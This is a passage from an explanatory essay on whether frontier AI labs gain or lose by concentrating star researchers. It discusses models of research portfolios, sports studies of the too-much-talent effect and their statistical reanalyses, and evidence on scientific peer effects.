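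Nobody has measured whether real disputes harm a research team this much. Bendersky and Hays estimated that a group one standard deviation higher in status conflict received a course grade about 0.9 points lower, against an average of 13.7, before they accounted for the interaction with task disagreement. Course grades do not translate into research output, but an effect of this size does not suggest that ordinary rivalry would usually wreck a team. Rivalry could still do a lab far more harm than this if it led someone to withhold even one warning about a training fault.

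The pace of hiring should also matter. If a lab brings in a dozen stars within a few months, they have no settled order to join, and the lab may have made several of them similar promises about their importance. A lab that adds one star a year to an established team should have less trouble. Bendersky and Hays suggest that early disputes might be useful if they produce a stable order, in which case the damage would fade as the team matured. Conflict could also ease because the losers leave, but the lab would then be without some of the people it had paid to gather.

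Separate projects will not entirely remove rivalry if they share the same chips. Bendersky and Hays classify disagreements about dividing resources as process conflict, which did not reduce information sharing in their data. But at an AI lab, a large share of the computing power can also show everyone whose ideas the leadership values, so an argument about chips can easily become one about rank. This should happen less at a lab with clear rules for allocating chips than at one where stars have to appeal to the chief executive.

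If status conflict is holding back a lab full of stars, its shared training runs should suffer more than its independent projects, and the worst problems should arise among people with overlapping expertise and no agreed leader. If the independent projects do just as badly, the cause is more likely something else, such as a shortage of chips or a poor choice of research.

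## The case for spreading researchers across labs

Even if a lab prevented every quarrel over rank, its stars might still do more for AI research in separate labs. A team searching for something new often uses only the best idea anyone proposes. Suppose a researcher's rating now measures the quality of their best idea, and a team's output equals the rating of its best member. With researchers rated 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, matched pairs produce 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 in total, while mixed pairs produce 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. Mixing produces more here, unlike in the O-ring model, because the second star in a matched pair adds nothing to the team's output.

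It makes sense to add the two teams' outputs together if the teams work on different problems. Some top researchers leave large labs to work on a problem of their own. For example, four leading Google researchers founded Discovery Loop to speed up scientific research with AI (Kumar, 2026, *Four top Google AI researchers form new startup*).

But if both teams want the same discovery, the field needs it only once. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) assumes that when rivals pursue the same goal, only the best result is of value to society. Manufacturers, for example, want only the best available technique. The best idea among the four researchers is worth 0.9 however they pair up. If the ratings are instead chances of success, the probability that all four fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25%, either way. Spreading stars out therefore helps with a shared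 goal only if it changes what they try.

### Independent attempts

Suppose one large lab has a 40% chance of a breakthrough. If its researchers instead formed two smaller labs with independent approaches, each might have a 25% chance. Both would fail 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% of the time, so the chance of at least one success would be about 44%. The field would do better, although each small lab would be much less likely to succeed than the large one. The two small labs together would match the large lab if each had a chance of just over 22.5%.

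A large lab could get the same 44% by running two independent teams, so the advantage comes from having different approaches rather than different employers. But the same few leaders would decide which plans to approve and how to divide the chips, so an approach they thought hopeless would get neither approval nor chips.

Researchers can pursue an approach their lab doesn't favor by starting a separate company. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, clashed with the company's leadership over the direction of research and left to found a start-up working on models with real-world reasoning, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025). David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems (Kahn, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, 2026).

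Some evidence suggests that star researchers narrow what the people around them try. *Two sides of the same coin* (2026) found that star inventors raised the technological impact of their teams' work but lowered its novelty. It attributes this loss partly to stars' tendency to stick to the technical path that made them successful. If stars led different labs, they would at least stick to different paths.

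The advantage of having two small labs shrinks if they copy each other. If they always took the same approach, they would succeed or fail together, and their combined chance of success would be only 25%. If they took the same approach one time in five and independent approaches otherwise, the chance would be 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 43.75% = 40%, which is no better than the single large lab.

AI labs seem to copy each other a lot. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found the lab Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview that there were "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". He said the success of scaling, the use of ever more data and computing power, had led everyone to do the same thing. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) also says that labs often build very similar products. According to the Radical Blog, published by a venture capital firm, more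 than 40 new labs led by researchers raised $40 billion over three years. If most of them train similar models in similar ways, the field has gained far fewer than 40 independent attempts.

Dasgupta and Maskin showed why competition can lead labs to choose similar approaches. When one lab takes an unusual approach, a rival is more likely to succeed if that lab fails. Society benefits from this, but the lab gets no reward for it. Unusual projects also cost more in their model, so rivals choose projects that are too similar.

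Splitting researchers up also fails if each lab is too small for the work. If the two small labs had only a 10% chance each, because neither could afford the necessary experiments, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 19%. In a RAND Corporation study, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) considered when the US Air Force should fund competing projects. The case for doing so was clearest when the advance sought was large, nobody knew which approach was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system.

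AI research often meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on what counts as a prototype. Sutskever pointed out that AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, ran on two graphics chips. The experiments in the original paper on the transformer, the design behind modern language models, each used at most 64. Sutskever has an interest in this argument. His company had raised $3 billion in total, while Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that larger labs divide their chips among many more projects. But he agreed with Patel that the transformer became the standard design only after others had tested it with more and more computing power. A small lab may therefore be able to find such an idea but lack the computing power to show how much it matters.

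New labs can also struggle to keep researchers. Several left Thinking Machines, a start-up that had raised about $2 billion, and at least one of them went to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) took the departures as a sign of how hard it is for new labs to compete with established ones.

### How ideas reach other labs

Elite researchers can build on each other's work without sharing an employer if their ideas spread between labs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes three ways this happens: researchers at different labs gossip, change jobs, and reconstruct a rival's innovation from public information.

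Researchers can reconstruct another lab's advance from little information. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a rival within seven months. The team knew the general design but not the details or the training innovations, which DeepMind published on the day the rival system came out. The academics' system scored 80% on one measure of accuracy, while AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Several labs also produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, within months of OpenAI's o1, the first such model. Some used several times less computing power for training.

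Rivals also benefit just from knowing that something is possible. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running barrier that others broke soon after Roger Bannister did. Once one lab succeeds, the rest know that the effort can succeed, and they commit people and chips to it. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a history of the transistor, according to which perhaps 25 organisations could have built one by the end of 1947 if they had merely known that it could exist. Sutskever expects the same of future breakthroughs in AI. He thinks a new product will show competitors that a different approach can succeed, even though it won't show them how the product works.

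Epoch AI doubts that such spillovers can make up for a tenfold gap in computing power. Even a lab that understood a rival's innovation the day it was released might need three months to train a new model, while the rival moved further ahead. Epoch AI also cites an estimate that when other firms in similar technologies increase their research spending by 10%, a firm's own market value rises by 2–3%. That is a substantial benefit, but it won't turn a small lab into a leader. The field as a whole can still benefit without followers catching up, though, if spillovers save some researchers from rediscovering what others already know.

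Ideas also spread from a lab that gathers elite researchers, and these spillovers make gathering them both less necessary and less harmful to everyone else. But spillovers are a poor substitute for some of what colleagues do. Outsiders can't warn a model's designers about a mistake in an experiment they have never heard of, even if they later learn that the finished model works.

Labs stay more independent when ideas spread between them only after those ideas have worked. If a lab drops its own approach because of gossip about a rival's plans, the field loses an attempt that might have succeeded. Copying a method that has already worked does little harm, because the search for that method is over.

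### Why stars might choose each other anyway

Even if star researchers would do more good apart, their incentives may lead them to work together. In *The Simple Economics of Discovery*, Banchio and Carnehl (2026) present a model in which able researchers team up even though other arrangements would produce more discoveries.

They treat a discovery as a match between a problem and a method that solves it. Edison knew that he wanted a durable electric light and ran 6,000 trials to find a way to make one. Theodore Maiman had the opposite difficulty with the laser, which he called "a solution looking for a problem". In the model, each problem has one method that solves it. Similar problems tend to need similar methods, but the further a problem is from existing knowledge, the less predictable its method becomes. A researcher divides a limited budget of time, money or effort between exploring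 problems and mastering methods:

cost per problem × range of problems + cost per method × range of methods ≤ budget

In the model, a researcher makes a discovery if at least one of the problems they explore can be solved with a method they have mastered. More able researchers have larger budgets, which improve their chances with diminishing returns. Two researchers who form a team pool their budgets and divide the work according to what each is relatively better at. Working together helps them, but a more able partner raises a strong researcher's chances by less than it raises a weak researcher's.

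Invented numbers show what follows when the members of each team split the rewards equally.

| Team | Chance of a discovery | Each member's share |
|---|---|---|
| Two strong researchers | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| One strong, one weak | 0.65 | 0.325 |
| Two weak researchers | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Two mixed teams would make 1.30 discoveries on average, and two matched teams only 1.20. But a strong researcher gets 0.40 with a strong partner and 0.325 with a weak one, so the strong researchers choose each other and the weak ones are left to work together. Under their assumptions, Banchio and Carnehl prove in general that the ablest researchers team up with each other, although society would do best if they were paired with the least able.

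The result depends on the fixed split. In the example, a weak researcher could offer a strong one 0.42 of a mixed team's 0.65 and keep 0.23, leaving both better off than in matched teams. AI companies negotiate pay individually, so a weaker lab could in principle make such an offer. A fixed split describes scientific credit better, since nobody can sell their share of the credit for a famous model. If strong researchers still gather when pay is flexible, they may produce more together, or the leading labs may be paying for market share as well as discoveries.

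The model also assumes that every team has a separate project and that each discovery is worth the same. In the example, if both teams sought the same discovery, there would be an 88% chance that at least one found it under either arrangement. Frontier labs share many goals, so the loss from star teams may be much smaller than the model implies. The model also leaves out spillovers and a lab's supply of chips. Researchers in the model take their budgets with them when they move, but if a star's budget is mostly the employer's computing power, moving to a lab with fewer chips shrinks it.

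A more basic difficulty is that the model concerns teams of two, not labs. Banchio and Carnehl mention private research units that pair their newest engineers with their most knowledgeable mentors. A lab that had hired every star could do the same. Their result is therefore an argument against putting stars on the same team, and it counts against gathering them in one lab only if the lab would then pair them with each other.

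There is also evidence against the claim that a strong partner adds less to a strong researcher than to a weaker one. Bonhomme (2021), in *Teams*, followed economists and inventors as they moved between teams to estimate what each person contributed. In both groups, highly able people who worked together produced more than their separate contributions would predict. The method assumes that people don't choose partners because they already know a project is promising. If two leading economists team up when they have an unusually good idea, some of the apparent benefit of the partnership comes from the idea.

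### Secrecy and wasted work

Advocates of gathering can reply that separate labs now share much less than the case for spreading requires. When Patel asked Sutskever how machines might learn as efficiently as people, Sutskever said he had opinions but circumstances made them hard to discuss. *The AI frontier is closing* (Heath, 2026) describes a meeting in San Francisco where researchers worried that talent, computing power and data were concentrating in a few closed labs. If top researchers were spread across labs that keep their results secret, they would lose their daily exchange of ideas and have little to replace it. The case for spreading is stronger when the new labs publish.

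Secrecy also causes labs to repeat each other's failures. If two labs run ten experiments each and six are the same in both, they test only 14 different ideas, while one lab with their combined chips could test 20. Dasgupta and Maskin warned that counts of simultaneous discoveries probably understate such duplication, because historians seldom record failed attempts. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so whatever they learn from rivals has not removed their need to experiment.

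Competition can also send too many researchers to the same problems. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) found that a competitive market puts too many resources into the research areas with the highest returns. New labs that all pursue the most profitable kind of model would fit this pattern, and adding another elite researcher to each would do little for neglected problems.

Some repeated work is useful, because a second attempt can succeed where the first made a mistake. In the model of *The road not taken*, a merger between firms reduces both duplicated research and the variety of projects they develop. In the example of the 14 ideas, joining the labs would free enough chips for six more experiments, but the field could still end up worse off if the new management cancelled the one unusual experiment that would have worked.

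## Evidence from sport on whether a team can have too much talent

If too many stars harm a team, teams full of them should do worse than teams with somewhat fewer. This is easiest to check in sport, because leagues publish every result and detailed statistics on every player. *Captains vs. All-Stars* points out that data on each person's contribution to a team are scarce in many other industries.

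Swaab, Schaerer and colleagues (2014) reported in *The Too-Much-Talent Effect* that, beyond a certain point, adding top players made football and basketball teams perform worse. They suggested that stars compete for status and coordinate badly as a result. Other researchers have since re-examined the data and found little sign of this decline.

### The original study

Swaab and colleagues first asked 37 volunteers to predict, on a ten-point scale, how well a firm would perform if 10% of its employees were top talent, if 20% were, and so on up to 100%. The average prediction rose with each increase in top talent, reaching 9.76 at 100%. Another 37 volunteers picked a national football team from equal numbers of star and ordinary players in each position. On average, they gave 9.74 of the 11 places to stars.

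The researchers then collected real results. For football, they used 415 records of national teams from the qualifying periods for the 2010 and 2014 World Cups. They counted players under contract to the world's highest-earning clubs as stars and measured performance by points in FIFA's world ranking. For basketball, they used 297 team seasons from the NBA, the main American league, between 2002 and 2012. They measured performance by the share of games won and counted players as stars if they were in the league's top third by estimated wins added, which estimates how many more games a team wins with a player than with a replacement.

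They also studied 300 team seasons of baseball, using a similar statistic. Baseball has low task interdependence, meaning that players need little coordination to do their work. Batters, for example, face the pitcher one at a time. If stars harm a team by disrupting coordination, baseball teams should suffer less.

For each sport, the researchers fitted a parabola:

performance = *a* + *b* × share of stars + *c* × (share of stars)²

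When *b* is positive and *c* is negative, the curve rises, flattens and then falls, with its peak at a star share of −*b*/2*c*. The table gives the coefficients before the researchers added control variables. The football coefficients are larger partly because they apply to the logarithm of ranking points.

| Sport | *b* | *c* | Share of stars at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 5.95 | −4.98 | 60% |
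| Basketball | 1.47 | −1.45 | 51% |
| Baseball | 0.76 | −0.49 | 78% |

The bend in the curve relating talent to team performance was statistically significant in football and basketball, and Swaab and colleagues concluded that adding another star beyond the peak makes a team worse. In baseball, the bend was borderline significant and lost significance once they added controls, and they reported that the curve never turned down.

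The size of the supposed harm depends heavily on the controls. When the researchers controlled for roster size, games played, free-throw accuracy and the previous season's record, the basketball coefficients became 1.61 and −1.83, and the peak moved from 51% to 44% stars. On that curve, a team with 64% stars, about the highest share in the data, would win six fewer games in an 82-game season than a team at the peak, compared with two fewer without the controls.

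The contrast with baseball is also smaller than it looks. Win percentages vary about half as much in baseball as in basketball, so baseball's coefficients should be smaller too. Adjusted for this, the baseball curve bends between half and three-quarters as sharply as the basketball curve.

To test their explanation, Swaab and colleagues built an index of coordination in basketball. It combined assists (passes that lead directly to a score), the percentage of shots that went in, and defensive rebounds (recovering the ball after an opponent misses). When they added this index to the analysis of wins, *c* shrank from −1.83 to −1.23. They took this as evidence that poor coordination accounts for part of the harm.

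However, a team that makes more of its shots will win more games regardless of how well its members cooperate, so the index partly measures winning itself. The coefficients for coordination (7.13 and −6.07) also put its peak at 59% stars, whereas wins peaked at 44%. Worse coordination can't explain why wins began to fall at 44%, because coordination was still improving at that point, according to the index.

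### Why a bent curve need not mean a decline

*Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) explains how a fitted parabola can turn down when real performance only levels off. The best-fitting parabola is the one closest to the data overall, so the range with the most observations influences its shape most. If performance rises steeply in that range and then flattens, the parabola has to bend sharply to fit, and it keeps bending where there are too few observations to change its shape much.

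Simonsohn's example was a survey of workers in which heavy users of AI seemed less creative than moderate users. About 38% of the workers were near the bottom of the seven-point scale for AI use, and fewer than 10% were near the top. When Simonsohn removed the workers near the bottom, the downturn in creativity at the top disappeared, even though all the heavy users were still in the data.

National football teams are an extreme case of such lopsided data. On average, only 7% of a team's players were stars, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. The published curve peaked at 60%, more than three standard deviations above the average, and ran to 100%. In *Should this paper in Psychological Science be retracted?* (2016), the statistician Andrew Gelman relayed a question from a reader, Jeremy Koster, about which football teams consist entirely of elite players. Gelman redrew the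 curve from 0 to 50%, where he expected nearly all the real teams to be, and it showed no decline.

Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2014), in *Thirty-somethings are Shrinking and Other U-Shaped Challenges*, proposed a more direct check, now known as the two-lines test:

1. Choose a break point that divides the teams into those with a lower share of stars and those with a higher share.
2. Fit a separate straight line to each group, without forcing the lines to meet.
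3. Conclude that talent becomes harmful only if the first line rises and the second falls, both by a statistically significant amount.

Each line estimates the average slope over its own range. This is enough to tell whether teams with more stars tend to win more or less often in that range, even if the true relationship isn't two straight lines.

The hard part is choosing the break point. Nelson and Simonsohn originally put it at the peak of the parabola. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, compared several methods on simulated data and found this one the worst at detecting real declines. Its replacement, the "Robin Hood" procedure, moves the break point to give the weaker line more statistical strength at the expense of the stronger one. A reader then found a case in which the new test gave false alarms about 20% of the time because the data were noisier in one range than in the other, and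 Simonsohn corrected how it calculates uncertainty. The older method, testing for a bend in a parabola, can give false alarms 100% of the time in some scenarios, according to *Two Lines*, the 2018 paper that set out the new test in full.

### What the reanalyses found

Nelson and Simonsohn contacted Swaab and colleagues, who proposed running the 2014 version of the test on all three of their data sets. Nelson and Simonsohn published the results, which again showed no decline in baseball. In basketball, the second line fell significantly (*p* = .026, meaning that if the true slope were zero, a slope at least this far from zero would occur about 2.6% of the time). In football, the second line was not significantly different from flat (*p* = .53).

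Even the basketball result was doubtful. Gelman noted that the researchers found a significant decline only after switching from the measure of talent in the paper's main text to one in its supplement. In response, Swaab and colleagues conceded that their strongest claim, that more talent can lead to worse performance, "may not be as robust as we initially thought". They argued that it would still matter if adding talent stopped improving performance, because stars usually cost more than average players. This is a fair point, but the volunteers had also expected diminishing returns. Gelman observed that their predictions rose more slowly at higher shares of talent, much as the real results did.

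Gula and colleagues rebuilt the basketball data and got a similar parabola, with a peak at 52% stars. Only 27 of the 297 team seasons were beyond that peak. They then applied the improved two-lines test, which put the break at 43%. The slope was 0.61 below the break and a practically flat 0.09 above it (*p* = .743).

They repeated the analysis on 64 NBA seasons, from 1955–56 to 2018–19 (1,417 team seasons). This time the second slope was clearly positive, at 0.31 (*p* = .013). Among teams that already had many stars, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of stars was associated with two or three extra wins in an 82-game season. Among teams with fewer stars, the same increase was associated with about six. A logarithmic curve, which flattens but never falls, usually fitted the data better than a parabola. The evidence on coordination also failed to hold up, because the bend was either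 not significant or put the peak at a higher share of stars than any real team had.

The flat slope in the original ten seasons doesn't rule out harm. A *p*-value of .743 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.5 on either side of 0.09, so the true slope could be substantially negative or positive. The longer record gives a narrower plausible range, about 0.07 to 0.55. But this is the average slope for all teams above 45% stars, and no team had more than 67%, so it can't show what would happen to a team with 80% stars.

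European football clubs come closer to that. Long, Graf and Bilalić studied 780 team seasons from seven leagues, using player ratings from the statistics site FotMob. Their loosest definition counted any player in the top 35% of the league as a star. Under that definition, enough clubs had more than 73% stars to estimate a separate slope for them. The table compares the slopes for the teams with the most stars in each sport.

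| Data | Definition of a star | Team seasons | Second slope | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball, 10 seasons | Top third | 297 | 0.09 | .743 |
| Basketball, 64 seasons | Top third | 1,417 | 0.31 | .013 |
| European football | Top 35% | 780 | 0.28 | .035 |
| European football | Top 25% | 780 | 0.29 | .003 |
| European football | Top 10% | 780 | 0.21 | .004 |

Long, Graf and Bilalić found diminishing returns to talent in football when they counted only the top 20%, 15% or 10% of players as stars. These stricter definitions are more relevant to AI labs. Some of the flattening may be a ceiling effect, because a club with many of the league's best players already wins most of its matches. With looser definitions of a star, a straight line described the data about as well as any curve, so they report in their abstract that talent did not even have diminishing returns.

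The basketball studies and the study of European clubs could miss harm from too much talent because they rated players on their performance in the same season as the team results being explained. If six excellent players joined one club and got in each other's way, they would play worse, their ratings would fall, and some would no longer count as stars. The data would then show a mediocre team with few stars, even though the club had brought in six.

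Ratings from the season before the players came together would largely avoid this problem. The original measure for national football teams is also less affected, because a player who quarrels with national teammates still has a contract with a rich club. But too few national teams were full of players from rich clubs for that measure to settle the question. The evidence for diminishing returns is fairly good, at least in basketball, while the case that too much talent harms a team is weak but not refuted.

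Money could make stars look more useful than they are, because rich clubs can afford better coaches and facilities as well as more stars.

In *Exploring the impact of specialist and generalist stars on organizational performance*, Nalbantis, Manger and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of star help a team. They used 8,244 team records from individual NBA games and treated the best player on each team as its star. Teams were about 3 percentage points more likely to win when their star used a wide range of attacking plays than when the star specialised.

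They explain the finding with Kremer's O-ring formula, in which a team's skill at each play is the product of its five players' skills. A specialist makes one play much stronger, but the opposing defence can prepare for it. A research problem doesn't adapt to a lab's strengths, so this doesn't undermine the earlier suggestion that a lab should hire stars with different specialties. The finding also held for teams that relied on one star rather than several, so it is little evidence of how stars work together.

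### How far a lab resembles a sports team

People have also applied the too-much-talent idea outside sport. *Ten simple rules for a department chair* advises university department heads to build a team, "not a collection of superstars". But research differs from sport in ways that could make gathering stars either more or less useful.

A basketball team can have only five players on court and a football team only eleven on the pitch, so when a club signs another star, someone has to sit out. *Talent concentration and competitive imbalance in European soccer* describes how managers of rich clubs may be tempted to sign too many talented players, partly to weaken their opponents, and leave some on the bench. A growing lab can give a new star a new project, so its returns from hiring stars should diminish more slowly than a club's.

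The sports studies also don't measure some of the harm from hoarding talent. Swaab and colleagues left out basketball players who appeared in fewer than 20% of a season's games, so a star who spent nearly the whole season on the bench didn't count. A lab that hired more star researchers than it could use would also waste their time.

Basketball players also have to share a ball, so five great scorers on the same team will each take fewer shots, even if they get on well. The Association for Psychological Science's *Not Enough Basketballs?* explains the original finding this way, using a phrase from sports analysts. Researchers can test several ideas at once, so basketball is too pessimistic a guide to exploratory research. It is a better guide to a large training run, in which everyone works on one model.

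Each win in sport is another team's loss, so teams in a league win half their games on average however the stars are distributed. These data therefore can't show whether gathering stars benefits a whole field. They also understate what a strong team gains, because its win rate can't exceed 100% even if its play keeps improving. Research output has no such limit, and one lab's discovery can help the others. Sport is a closer match for predicting which lab will lead, however, because one lab can move up the ranking only if another moves down.

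Other differences between sport and research mean that evidence from sport overstates the benefits of gathering researchers. Clubs can study years of public statistics before they sign a player, while a lab has to rely more on reputation and will sometimes pay a star's salary to someone who isn't a star. Star researchers also have more to argue about once they arrive, because no record shows who has the best research taste in the way that basketball statistics show who scored most last season.

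Even good measures of individual performance can mislead. *Ten simple rules for a department chair* cites an experiment by the zoologist William Muir, who bred two groups of hens for six generations. One group came from the cages with the highest average egg production and the other from the best individual layers. The first group became more productive. In the second, fighting reduced the average number of hens per cage from nine to three. The hens chosen for the second group had probably laid more than their cage-mates partly by bullying them.

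This evidence from breeding is weak when applied to people, and especially weak for a lab that hires adults for a few years. But a lab that hires researchers for their individual fame could also end up with some who gained it at their colleagues' expense. By contrast, *What Drives Team Success?* (2025) found that some people consistently raise their team's performance by more than their own skill would predict, and that this matters more as teams get larger. These people had a greater effect in teams whose members had worked together before, and a lab that has just hired a dozen stars will lack that shared experience.

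A football team must have a goalkeeper, and its coach decides who plays where, whereas a lab has to work out much of its division of labor for itself. Adam Galinsky, one of the researchers behind the original study, told Columbia Business School that a team whose members depend on each other needs different roles. His warning sign of too much talent was too many people wanting the same tasks while less visible work went undone. In a lab, stars may all want to design the next model and leave nobody to check the training data, a gap that would be harder to notice than a missing goalkeeper.

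## Evidence from science on whether stars raise each other's output

Scientists don't compete for a fixed number of wins, as teams in a sports league do, and publication records show who worked with whom and what they produced. If stars improve one another's work, scientists should produce more when they gain a star colleague and less when they lose one.

A peer effect is the change in one person's output caused by the quality of their colleagues. Comparing departments would overstate this effect, because good departments, like leading AI labs, attract people who are already productive, and because a new laboratory can raise everyone's output at once. The best evidence therefore comes from scientists who gained or lost a colleague for reasons unrelated to their own work.

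### Sharing a building

In April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jews and political opponents from the German civil service, which included most professors. By the end of 1934, universities had dismissed 13.6% of their physicists, 13.1% of their chemists and 18.3% of their mathematicians. Albert Einstein and John von Neumann were among them. Some departments lost outstanding scientists and others lost nobody.

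In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2008) studied the scientists who kept their posts. He collected the publications of physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all 33 German universities and technical universities from 1925 to 1938. If nearby colleagues matter, the output of scientists in departments with dismissals should have fallen relative to that of scientists in departments without them. Waldinger found no significant fall, whether he measured the loss by the number of colleagues or by their quality. He also found none when he counted only colleagues in the same specialty, such as the theoretical physicists in one department. In the published version, *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger (2012) concluded that even very high-quality scientists had no effect on the productivity of their local peers.

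This is compatible with Waldinger's other finding, that departments' output fell heavily after they lost stars. A department can lose the star's own papers and its best recruits even if the star's former colleagues write as much as before.

Students may be an exception. According to the abstract of another version of *Peer Effects in Science*, the quality of the local faculty was very important for PhD students, who don't yet have a professional network outside their university. A star at an AI lab might therefore do more for recent graduates than for other stars.

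Research on modern industry gives more support to the idea that working near peers raises output. The economist Enrico Moretti found that inventors produce more patents after they move to a city with a larger cluster of inventors in their field. But a cluster such as Silicon Valley contains many competing employers, so this is evidence for gathering researchers in one region rather than in one company. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic stays in the same cluster, because both companies are in San Francisco.

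### Sharing papers

Coauthors mattered much more than local colleagues in Waldinger's data. Losing a coauthor of average quality reduced an average scientist's output by 12.5% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Mathematicians rarely wrote papers together, so he couldn't test the effect in mathematics. The loss affected only scientists who had published with the dismissed colleague in the previous four years. Part of the drop in output came from papers the two would have written together, but scientists who lost a high-quality coauthor also published less outside that collaboration. These estimates come from the 2008 working paper, and the abstract of the 2012 version mentions only the result for local colleagues.

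Sudden deaths offer a similar test. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) started with 10,349 elite American life scientists, about 5% of the field, selected for their funding, citations, patents or honours. Of these, 112 died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. They identified 5,267 pairs of a star and a coauthor on a medical school's faculty, then matched the surviving coauthors with similar scientists whose star collaborators had not died.

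After a star died, their coauthors' output fell by 5–8% relative to the comparison group, with each paper weighted by how often other scientists cite its journal. The 8% figure includes papers written with the star. The fall took three or four years to become statistically significant, and the coauthors' output never recovered. The delay suggests that grief or disrupted projects weren't the main cause, since they would probably have done the most damage at the start.

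Azoulay and colleagues also checked whether the stars had mainly provided access to money and contacts. Coauthors of stars who had sat on grant panels at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, lost no more output than other coauthors. Coauthors of heavily cited stars lost more than average, while coauthors of heavily funded stars did not. This suggests that output fell because coauthors lost the star's ideas, although the researchers couldn't rule out other kinds of influence, such as help with journal editors.

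The 5% loss adds up because the average star in the data had 47 coauthors. If they were all equally productive, their combined loss would equal the entire output of more than two of them.

The study is weaker evidence that stars raise each other's output, because most of the coauthors were probably not stars. It mainly measures how much eminent scientists help less eminent ones. The loss was also smaller for older coauthors, and was indistinguishable from zero for those about 25 years into their careers. A lab that wanted to copy this benefit would give each star promising younger collaborators rather than a team of other established stars.

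*Don't follow the leader* (Kelty, Baten and colleagues, 2023) used a much stricter definition of a star, counting only the top 0.1% of physicists by h-index, or 303 out of 292,394. A scientist's h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of their papers have at least *h* citations each. Physicists who often collaborated with these stars published more than others and received more citations. But their papers introduced no more new combinations of concepts, and their advantage disappeared when Kelty and colleagues excluded the papers written with stars. This test is harsh because it removes the joint papers but not the time spent on them. The study also compares people who chose their collaborators, so it is weaker evidence about cause and effect than the studies of deaths and dismissals.

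Sharing a building could still help by leading people to write papers together. Chowdhary, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Team careers in science*, identified 511,550 groups of scientists who had published together persistently. In 75.8% of the groups, all the members were at the same university, and these groups tended to form faster and last longer. Some of the groups consist of professors and their students, and some scientists may take jobs near people they already work with. But a lab that puts researchers in the same place probably makes lasting collaborations more likely.

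Having more collaborators doesn't raise output in proportion. Petersen and Riccaboni (2012), in *Persistence and Uncertainty in the Academic Career*, related physicists' yearly papers to their number of coauthors:

papers per year ≈ *q* × (coauthors that year)^γ

Here *q* is a constant for each physicist, and γ measures how quickly output rises with the number of coauthors. If γ were 1, twice as many coauthors would mean twice as many papers. It was 0.68 for the 100 most cited physicists and about 0.5 for 100 other highly cited physicists and for 100 assistant professors. Doubling the number of coauthors therefore went with about 60% more papers in the first group and about 43% more in the others. The most cited physicists seem to get more out of a large group, but even they have diminishing returns. The formula doesn't account for the quality of the papers, and part of the link may exist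 because a physicist who writes more papers will have more coauthors.

### Sharing ideas

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay and colleagues found that a star's death most reduced the output of coauthors who worked on the same problems. Output fell by 12.2% among the quarter of coauthors whose papers' keywords overlapped most with the star's. Coauthors at the star's own institution lost no more than coauthors elsewhere. They treat this second result with caution, because a star may have helped nearby colleagues obtain laboratory space, and the institution may have compensated those colleagues after the death. But it agrees with what Waldinger found in Germany.

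University scientists can collaborate closely with people at other universities, but researchers at frontier labs can't write papers about secret training methods with a rival's staff. If the benefit comes from working together on similar problems, AI researchers may need to share an employer to get it. The finding that location matters little for university scientists is therefore weak evidence against gathering researchers in a secretive lab.

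A star's ideas can also keep other ideas out. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied subfields after the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists and compared them with similar subfields whose stars had survived, excluding the stars' own papers. The last column of the table multiplies each group's share of the papers by its change in output.

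| Who wrote the papers | Share before the death | Change after the death | Effect on the subfield's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The star's collaborators | 11% | −20.7% | −2.3% |
| Everyone else | 89% | +8.6% | +7.7% |

The two effects add up to a rise of 5.4%, close to the direct estimate of 5.2%. That estimate is imprecise, so the total may not have risen at all, but the people doing the work clearly changed. The newcomers came mainly from other fields and drew on different earlier research, and a disproportionate number of their papers became highly cited.

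Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used their control of money or journals to keep outsiders out. More outsiders entered when the star had been especially accomplished, which suggests that they had been reluctant to challenge such a person. Researchers at an AI lab could be just as reluctant to propose an approach that a famous colleague has dismissed. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields such as particle physics, where high costs concentrate the work in a few very large teams, and frontier AI has become more like those fields.

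Kelty and colleagues found a related loss of variety among a star's followers. Papers by the physicists who cited a star most often were on average 8% more similar to one another than papers by those who cited the star least.

In *German Jewish Emigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger studied chemists who fled to the United States from Nazi Germany. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' research fields, compared with the fields of other German chemists. The increase came from researchers new to those fields, and the inventors already there became no more productive. Agrawal and colleagues saw the same pattern in a study of arrivals in evolutionary biology departments.

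The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied the Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed. American mathematicians who worked on similar topics became less productive, probably because the newcomers competed with them for the few extra university posts. American chemistry may have had more room to grow. A frontier lab is more like the mathematics departments if its researchers already compete for a fixed supply of chips.

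### Weak members, large teams and too many leaders

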